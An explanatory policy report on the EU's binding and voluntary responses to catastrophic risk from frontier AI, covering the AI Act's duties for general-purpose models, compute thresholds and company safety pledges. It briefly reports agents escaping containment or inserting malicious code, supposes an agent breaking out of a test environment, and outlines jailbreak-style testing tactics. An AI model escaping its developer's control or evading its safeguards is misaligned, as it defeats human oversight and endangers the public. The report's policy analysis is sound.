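# Binding rules and dialogue in the EU's response to catastrophic risk from frontier AI

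## The risk, the policy tools and who decides in the EU

The European Union (EU) has two broad ways to respond to the risk that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models could cause harm on a very large scale. It can pass binding laws, or it can bring companies and governments together for summits, talks and non-binding pledges. By the autumn of 2026 it was doing both. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, had bound the developers of these models since 2 August 2025. On 16 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), told the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier", according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Pacing means slowing the development of more capable models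 so that safety work can keep up. She set no date for the meeting. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* reports that she also called the AI Act a crucial part of Europe's guardrails in the same speech.

The Act is a binding measure, which means that its addressees must follow it by law and an authority or court can enforce it. The invitation is a soft tool, as are summit declarations, pledges and codes that create no legal obligation of their own.

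### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. An unchanged model therefore leaves the frontier when more capable ones overtake it.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm. Policymakers mostly focus on three ways AI could cause it, and all three appear in the Paris Call, a joint text that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026. Its signatories want model evaluations to concentrate on cybersecurity, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and on loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). In a case of weapons misuse, someone with little laboratory training could follow a model's step-by-step advice to produce a dangerous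 pathogen. In a cyberattack, a hostile group could use a model to find unknown flaws in the software behind a power grid and break into dozens of operators at once. Loss of control would mean that an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own, leaves the environment meant to contain it and keeps acting while its developer tries to stop it. Von der Leyen told Parliament that agents had already escaped such environments or inserted malicious code, and Help Net Security reports that she treated these cases as an early sign of worse to come.

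*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build on the model.

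Under this definition, systemic risk is a wider concept than catastrophic risk because it does not require mass casualties or irreversible damage. For example, a discriminatory flaw that thousands of products inherited from one leading model could qualify as a systemic risk, though few people would call it a catastrophe.

The Act also does not cover the full extent of the danger. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Most of these duties depend on "placing on the market", which is when the provider first makes the model available in the EU. Article 3 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the Act therefore regulates only models on the EU market. The legal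 basis helps to explain this limit. EU law on AI rests largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU the power to harmonise rules for the internal market. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the same article.

The market test matters most for internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company without offering it to customers. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital treats models with systemic risk more strictly because of the harm they could do. How far the Act covers such a model before its release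 is debatable.

### The range of tools

The table lists the tools from hardest to softest. The law sets only one of the durations, the objection period for delegated acts. The others come from specific cases with known dates or are rough estimates.

| Tool | Who writes it | Who can change it | Time it takes | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Parliament and Council, on a new Commission proposal | Over three years for the AI Act; about eight months for its 2026 amendment | Fines and orders, subject to court review |
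| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting national experts | The Commission; Parliament or Council can block the act or revoke the power | Months of drafting, then three to six months for objections | The same as for the regulation that it amends or supplements |
| Implementing act | The Commission, with a vote by a committee of member states | The Commission, by the same procedure | Usually several months | Depends on the duty in the underlying regulation |
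| Commission guidelines | The Commission | The Commission | Months, sometimes more than a year | Nothing directly; the company may be breaking the regulation itself |
| Code tied to a legal duty | Independent experts, with input from providers and others; the AI Office organises the work | The AI Office, through a new round of drafting | About ten months for the 2025 Code of Practice | No fine for leaving the code; the company must show compliance another way |
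| Public pledge | A company, alone or with governments | The company, at any time | Days to months | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Summit declaration | Government negotiators | The signatories, by agreeing a new text | Weeks to months | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Private dialogue | Nobody; the host sets an agenda | The participants | Weeks to arrange | There is no commitment to break |

An EU regulation takes a long time to pass because three institutions have to deal with it. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) records, and the law followed on 8 July, which was quick by EU standards. The Commission had wanted the start date of some obligations to depend on its later finding that technical standards were ready, but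 Parliament and the Council both refused and wrote fixed dates into the law, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

A regulation has the compensating advantage that it can impose penalties. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the grounds include giving misleading answers to a request for information and refusing to open a model for evaluation. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

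Delegated acts let the Commission adjust parts of a regulation, such as the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, without reopening the whole law. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 51*, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) counts as having high-impact capabilities unless the provider can show otherwise, and the Commission can amend that number by delegated act as technology changes. *Article 97*, in the European Commission's edition, lets either Parliament or the Council stop a delegated act by objecting within three months, or within six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also revoke the power altogether. The Commission could thus change, within a year, which models the threshold covers. It could not use a delegated act to create a licence for training runs, for example, because the EU treaties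 reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislators.

The Commission can also designate an individual model as carrying systemic risk, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. The Commission's guidance on AI agents lists a model's autonomy and tool use as factors that can determine whether it is designated.

Implementing acts set out how to apply a rule uniformly. For example, the European Commission must adopt one on the procedure for fines. It can also use one to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU, as it explains in its answers about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

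Guidelines and codes fall between binding rules and dialogue. On 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on who must comply with them, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Such guidelines show a company how its supervisor interprets the law, so ignoring them is risky, though the Court of Justice has final authority over what the law means.

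The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary. Under the Act, the AI Office organises the process of drawing it up and may involve providers, civil society, industry and academics, according to Akin Gump's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. The law firm Jones Day notes that providers may rely on it to show that they meet their legal duties. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must prove compliance in another way. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

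The Paris Call imposes no legal duty. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), under the heading "Diplomatic statement". It is a summit declaration for the governments and a pledge for the companies. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, while the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

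A private dialogue such as the one von der Leyen offered does not have to produce a written text. Its value depends on what the participants learn from each other and on whether it later leads the Commission to make a proposal or an enforcement decision.

### What each institution can do

The Commission holds most of the policy tools. It alone can normally propose EU legislation, it writes delegated and implementing acts, and it supervises providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office, which handles this supervision day to day, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The people who investigate a provider therefore work for the same institution whose President invites that provider to talks.

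The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, decide together on laws the Commission proposes. Neither can start a law alone. Parliament may formally request a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. This limited Parliament in October 2026, when its members wanted to revive the AI Liability Directive, a draft law on compensation for harm from AI that the Commission had withdrawn. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

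The European Council, which is a separate body from the Council, consists of the heads of state or government, its own president and the President of the Commission. It sets the EU's political direction but has no legislative function under the Treaty on European Union.

A company's duties under EU law must come from an act that the treaties make binding, chiefly a regulation, a decision addressed to that company, or national law that carries out a directive. Much of what EU politicians did about AI in the autumn of 2026 created no such duties. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that on 12 November Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that called, among other things, for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. TRT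 Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* describes the resolution as non-binding. Such a resolution states Parliament's opinion and puts pressure on the Commission, but does not require providers to change anything.

The next day the 27 leaders met in Dublin and discussed AI with the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU had planned the informal meeting for "open political discussion", according to its *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported. Even if they had agreed on strict new rules, the Commission would still have had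 to draft them, and Parliament and the Council would have had to adopt them.

Von der Leyen's September speech, her State of the Union address, had the same status. The address is a yearly statement of priorities that the treaties do not require. It goes back to a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2026).

### Binding and effective

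A rule's legal status determines whether it is binding, but whether it works depends on what companies do and whether the risk falls as a result.

A binding rule can go unenforced. Article 101 of the Act allows but does not require the Commission to impose fines, and under Article 113 that power began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The EU's budget deficit rules were also binding, yet in August 2016 the Council set at zero the fines that Spain and Portugal faced for failing to correct excessive deficits. Companies can also comply with a rule while the danger grows in areas it does not cover, such as models they have not yet released.

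Conversely, people sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA. No law required it, but laboratories largely held off until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety conditions in February 1975. The parallel with frontier AI is loose. Berg was addressing a small research community with little money at stake in the delay, whereas an AI company that slows down may lose customers to a rival that does not. If its interests change, the company can choose to drop a pledge but not a legal duty. The duty will restrain it, however, only if the Commission is willing and able to act.

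## 2021 to 2024: how the AI Act came to cover frontier models

The AI Act began as a law about the uses of AI. The duties that now bind frontier developers entered the text during the negotiations, mostly in 2023.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems into risk tiers, as the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records. It would have banned some practices and set strict requirements for high-risk systems, including on testing and training data. Limited-risk systems would only have had to be transparent with their users, and the rest would have faced little or no new burden.

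A system's tier depended largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's edition of Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A tool for ranking job applicants, for instance, is high-risk because of that purpose. If its developer had built it on another company's general model, the proposal put the duties on the developer, not on the company behind the model. General-purpose models were not in the initial draft, and Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

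OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People used it to write code, draft letters and ask about their symptoms, so it had no single intended purpose that could place it in a risk tier. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council's text left the Commission to decide later, in an implementing act, how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament, acting after ChatGPT had been public for half a year, went further and proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database, whatever product it was used in.

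### The dispute over self-regulation

In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, the three largest member states tried to remove these duties from the law. France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models in a joint paper that Reuters saw, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) described the codes as an interim solution. Developers would have had to write model cards, documents that give details about a model.

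The governments gave two reasons, according to The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation*. They opposed "untested norms", and they held that a law on AI should regulate applications because the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. France and Germany also had an industrial interest, as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that built such models and opposed strict rules for them.

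The argument about applications is sound for the job-applicant tool, because the employer and the tool's developer know the setting and can check whether the ranking is fair. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen will not register that use with an authority or carry out an impact assessment. The model's developer is the only regulated party that can find out beforehand whether the model gives such help, and then restrict access or train the model to refuse. The objection to untested norms was stronger, because in 2023 no accepted test could show whether a model was safe enough. But the codes of conduct would have lacked such tests too. The three governments' plan would have changed who bore the consequences while the tests were immature, since a company that did poorly under a code would have faced no penalty.

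Parliament's negotiators continued to insist on binding duties rather than codes of conduct. Its representatives had walked out of a technical meeting earlier in November when large member states asked to drop the rules on foundation models. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that weakening or losing the Act over this issue would be a historic failure.

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the last days of the talks in a file dated 6 December, set out light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. Both sets of duties would be legally binding, as Parliament wanted. The proposal also kept the codes that the three governments favoured, but as a way for providers to show that they met their legal duties. Providers that did not follow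 a code would have to show this by other means. If no adequate code was ready in time, the Commission could write rules itself by implementing act.

Negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The deal excluded national security from the Act's scope, as the Council of the EU (2024) confirmed in its note on the final compromise text.

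Most of the December draft's chapter on models survived into the enacted law, though two changes of wording matter. The draft required a provider outside an approved code to demonstrate other means of compliance "for approval of the Commission", which could have worked as a kind of permit for companies that refused the code. The final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, changed this to "for assessment by the Commission". The other change concerned the technical threshold for the heavier duties. The draft empowered the Commission to update it, whereas the Act says the Commission "shall" do so when necessary.

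### Which models the Act covers

The duties apply in steps, and the first is to determine whether a company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3 counts a company as a provider even if it had someone else develop the model or gives the model away. A company can make a model available in many ways, including as a download, a cloud service, a programming interface or an app with the model inside, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models.

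Article 3 gives no numerical threshold for generality, so the Commission added a rule of thumb. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and the model can generate language, images from text or video from text. It may still exclude a large model that can do only one narrow task, or include a smaller one that is good at many tasks.

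According to the same FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their customers. It also leaves a gap. Removing a model's trained refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, so a group that did this to a freely downloadable model and published the result would normally not be a provider in the Commission's reading.

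The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, for its reporting duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training a model at the European threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

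### Working out the compute threshold

A provider can estimate where its model stands before training begins. A common approximation for today's language models is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the text forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

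For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. The table also shows the size at which a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold, and a real model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in December 2024.

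| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Model at the threshold | about 111 billion | 15 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Only above this size |
| Second example | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion, out of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

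The formula covers only the main training run. According to the European Commission's edition of *Recital 111*, the legal count also includes computation used for generating synthetic training data and for fine-tuning, if its purpose is to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The 70-billion-parameter model is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold. If its developer used more than that on later rounds of training, the model would exceed the threshold even though its number of parameters had not changed.

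### Why computation is an imperfect sign of danger

Legislators had good reasons to choose computation. Developers must book chips for a large training run well ahead, so they know roughly how much computation it will use before anyone can test the finished model. The total is also harder to distort than a benchmark score, whether by accident or by gaming the test. More computation has, on the whole, produced more capable models. Recital 111 nonetheless calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

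The approximation fails in several ways. Better training methods get the same capability from fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading models, yet on this estimate it used about a third of the threshold amount, because only a small part of the network is active for each token. Developers can also make a finished model more useful by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools and software that guide it through a task. None of this adds to the training total. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or because of such tools and software.

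The threshold can also capture mediocre models, because a company can use 10²⁵ operations inefficiently. The amount of computation also doesn't show how well a model refuses dangerous requests, or whether anyone can download its weights (the trained parameters).

The definition behind the threshold creates a deeper problem. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the legal bar rises whenever the frontier advances. But if a model could help a novice produce a pathogen in 2025, it can still do so in 2027, when better models have overtaken it. The Commission would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow to single out the most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve to catch every model with a given dangerous capability.

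Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for what regulators do not know about these models, and that the law makes this uncertainty permanent. The criticism fits the general definition well. It applies less to the figure of 10²⁵, because a provider can use it to tell fairly clearly in advance whether its model qualifies, even if the result sometimes has little to do with danger.

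One way the Commission can correct the threshold's errors under the Act is to designate an individual model below it for the heavier duties. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of business and private users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, a figure kept from the December 2023 draft. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be designated because of what it can do or because many companies depend on it.

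Designation suits unusual cases because it requires the Commission to notice the model, gather evidence and make a decision. Much of that evidence may not exist until after release. According to Recital 111, people may better understand the full range of a model's capabilities once it is on the market.

The Commission can also change the threshold for everyone through a delegated act under Article 51. It must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient, and it can add benchmarks as further indicators. The Commission decides whether a change is necessary, and it has no deadline for making one. Its edition of Article 51, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still had the original threshold two years after the Act was published.

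### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, a provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks run from the day the condition is met or the day it becomes known that it will be met, so they can begin before the model exists. A company that decided on 1 March to do a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if the run lasted until summer. According to Recital 112, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this early notice is especially relevant to the compute threshold.

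The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It has to show, with well-supported arguments, that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks even though it meets the condition. For example, a company that had trained a large but weak model could submit test results showing that the model was far less capable than the leading ones. If the arguments are not good enough, the Commission must reject them.

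According to the European Commission's FAQ, if the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the heavier duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold. A provider that stopped its safety work while waiting for an answer would therefore risk having broken the law throughout.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the request fails, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade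 secrets.

### Documentation for every general-purpose model

All providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties under the European Commission's edition of *Article 53*, whether or not their model presents systemic risk. They must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
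- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market.

*Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents of the technical file, which vary with the model's size and risk profile. The file covers the model's architecture, training data, computation and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the provider has to add its evaluation methods and results, a description of any adversarial testing it did, and the steps it took to adapt the model's behaviour.

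Providers of open-source models do not have to produce the first two items if the licence is truly free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which matters for safety because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

Documentation can make a model safer only if others use it. A hospital supplier that knows a model's weak points can design around them, and an inspector with the test results can see whether the developer overlooked a danger. However, authorities see the technical file only if they request it, because providers do not submit it for review before release.

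### The four duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55, the part of the Act that bears most directly on catastrophic risk, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Providers must test the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This must include adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the model do what it should not. For example, a tester with a background in virology might spend days trying to extract the missing steps of a dangerous procedure by splitting the question into harmless-looking parts or posing as a vaccine researcher. The provider must document these tests and use them to find and reduce systemic risks. Under *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The recital lists internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives,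 so the Act itself does not require a company to let outsiders test every model.

**Assessment and mitigation.** Providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. If the virologist succeeds, the provider must act on the result, for example by retraining the model, filtering certain requests, limiting access to vetted researchers or postponing the release. The article covers risks from a model's development, market release and use, but does not list them. A recital in the December 2023 draft did, and the enacted Recital 110 kept much of its list: lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems controlling models that do not follow human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recital 110 also names discrimination and disinformation.

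**Incident reporting.** Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay"; Article 55 sets no number of hours or days. Article 3 defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

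- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is based on harm that has already occurred. If an agent broke out of its test environment and a technician stopped it before it damaged anything, the event would not clearly qualify. This is a drawback for rare and very large harms, because near misses may be the only evidence available before the first disaster.

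Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The main concern is theft, because someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters or monitoring. The company's other safeguards then become much less effective. The word "adequate" leaves open which threats the protection must withstand, and a foreign intelligence service is far harder to stop than a careless employee.

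The legislators mostly left open how detailed these duties should be. Providers may rely on the Code of Practice until European harmonised standards exist. A provider that complied with such a standard would be legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

### No licence and no number

The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but not to obtain a licence before release. Under Article 52, providers notify the Commission that a model exists or will exist. Notification does not start a waiting period, and the provider may place the model on the market without a favourable reply.

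EU law is stricter with some other products. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has weighed the trial data and authorised it. The AI Act itself requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system such as the job-applicant tool goes on the market, although in most cases the provider carries it out alone. The Act requires no comparable check before the most capable general-purpose models go on the market.

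The Act also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, although Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. European aviation rules, by contrast, require any failure that would cause a catastrophe in a large aircraft to be extremely improbable, which in practice means a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work with that figure because they have decades of data on how parts fail. Nobody had similar data on how often a frontier model would help a terrorist or escape control, so a limit such as one in a million would have given a false impression of precision.

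Without a numerical limit, though, two companies can run the same tests, get the same results and reach different decisions about release, and each can argue that it has mitigated the risk. To prove a breach, the Commission has to show that a company's assessment or safeguards fell short of the state of the art. That is harder than showing that the company exceeded a fixed limit, especially when the company knows the model far better than the inspectors do.

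Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the rules on these models as a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, but they doubt whether authorities can enforce the rules and whether the rules will hold up as the technology changes. The duties are proactive in that they require developers to look for dangers before anyone is harmed. The AI Office's strongest powers are more reactive. It can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That can work well when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch off access within hours. If the company has published the weights, a recall will not reach the copies on other people's computers.

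## 2023 to early 2026: summits and company pledges

While the EU negotiated and adopted the AI Act, governments also asked AI companies for voluntary promises. The table lists the main initiatives up to February 2026.

| Initiative | Who made the promise | What they promised | Deadline | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Testing, protection of model weights, public reporting | None | Nobody had the task |
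| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments wrote it for companies to adopt | Risk management, security and transparency | None | Readers of the companies' own reports, from 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | None for companies | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A safety framework, and no development or deployment above its risk thresholds | The February 2025 summit in France | Readers of the frameworks; outside assessors if the company chose |
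| EU AI Pact, September 2024 | More than 100 companies | Early preparation for the AI Act | A public report after a year | Readers of those reports |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Inclusive and trustworthy AI | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations | Wider access to AI and its benefits | None | Nobody |

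### The first promises, 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outsiders. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, share information about risks and tell the public what their models could and could not do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count eight commitments. Some, such as watermarking AI-generated images, had little to do with catastrophic risk.

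The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. A company could therefore release a model about as powerful as GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model. Apple signed in July 2024.

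WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's briefing, points out that the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House specified no common tests or benchmarks. The White House also set up no way to monitor the companies. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

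The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, published its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. The code contains eleven commitments and came out of talks begun at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May. Von der Leyen urged companies to sign it, but there was no signing comparable to the one at the White House. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, did not open a system for companies to report how they applied the code until February 2025. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes their answers but does not audit them.

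The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported that the United States and China both backed the declaration, which encouraged frontier developers to be open about how they measured and reduced potential harm. The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted by Chambers in Technology Record). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed this international consensus and approved of the "particularly strong responsibility" that the text placed on frontier developers. It was unusual for the United States and China to agree on a written description of the danger, but the declaration did not require companies to do anything.

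On the summit's second day, a group of governments and leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral, reached a separate, more practical agreement that governments should help test new models before and after release. No company committed to handing over a specific model by a specific date.

### The Seoul promise to stop

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. They were more demanding of companies than any earlier pledge. The sixteen signatories included the leading American laboratories, Mistral, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explaining how the company would keep the risks below them and what it would do if it failed.

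For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that lets someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It would test for this before release and, where appropriate, during training. If the model came close, the company would add filters and tighten security. If testers could still get round the filters and no other safeguard worked, the company would have to stop. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" where "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

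On paper, the Seoul promise goes further than the AI Act in two ways. The Act has no explicit rule that a company must stop when its safeguards fail. The promise also covers development, so it applies even to a model that never leaves the company.

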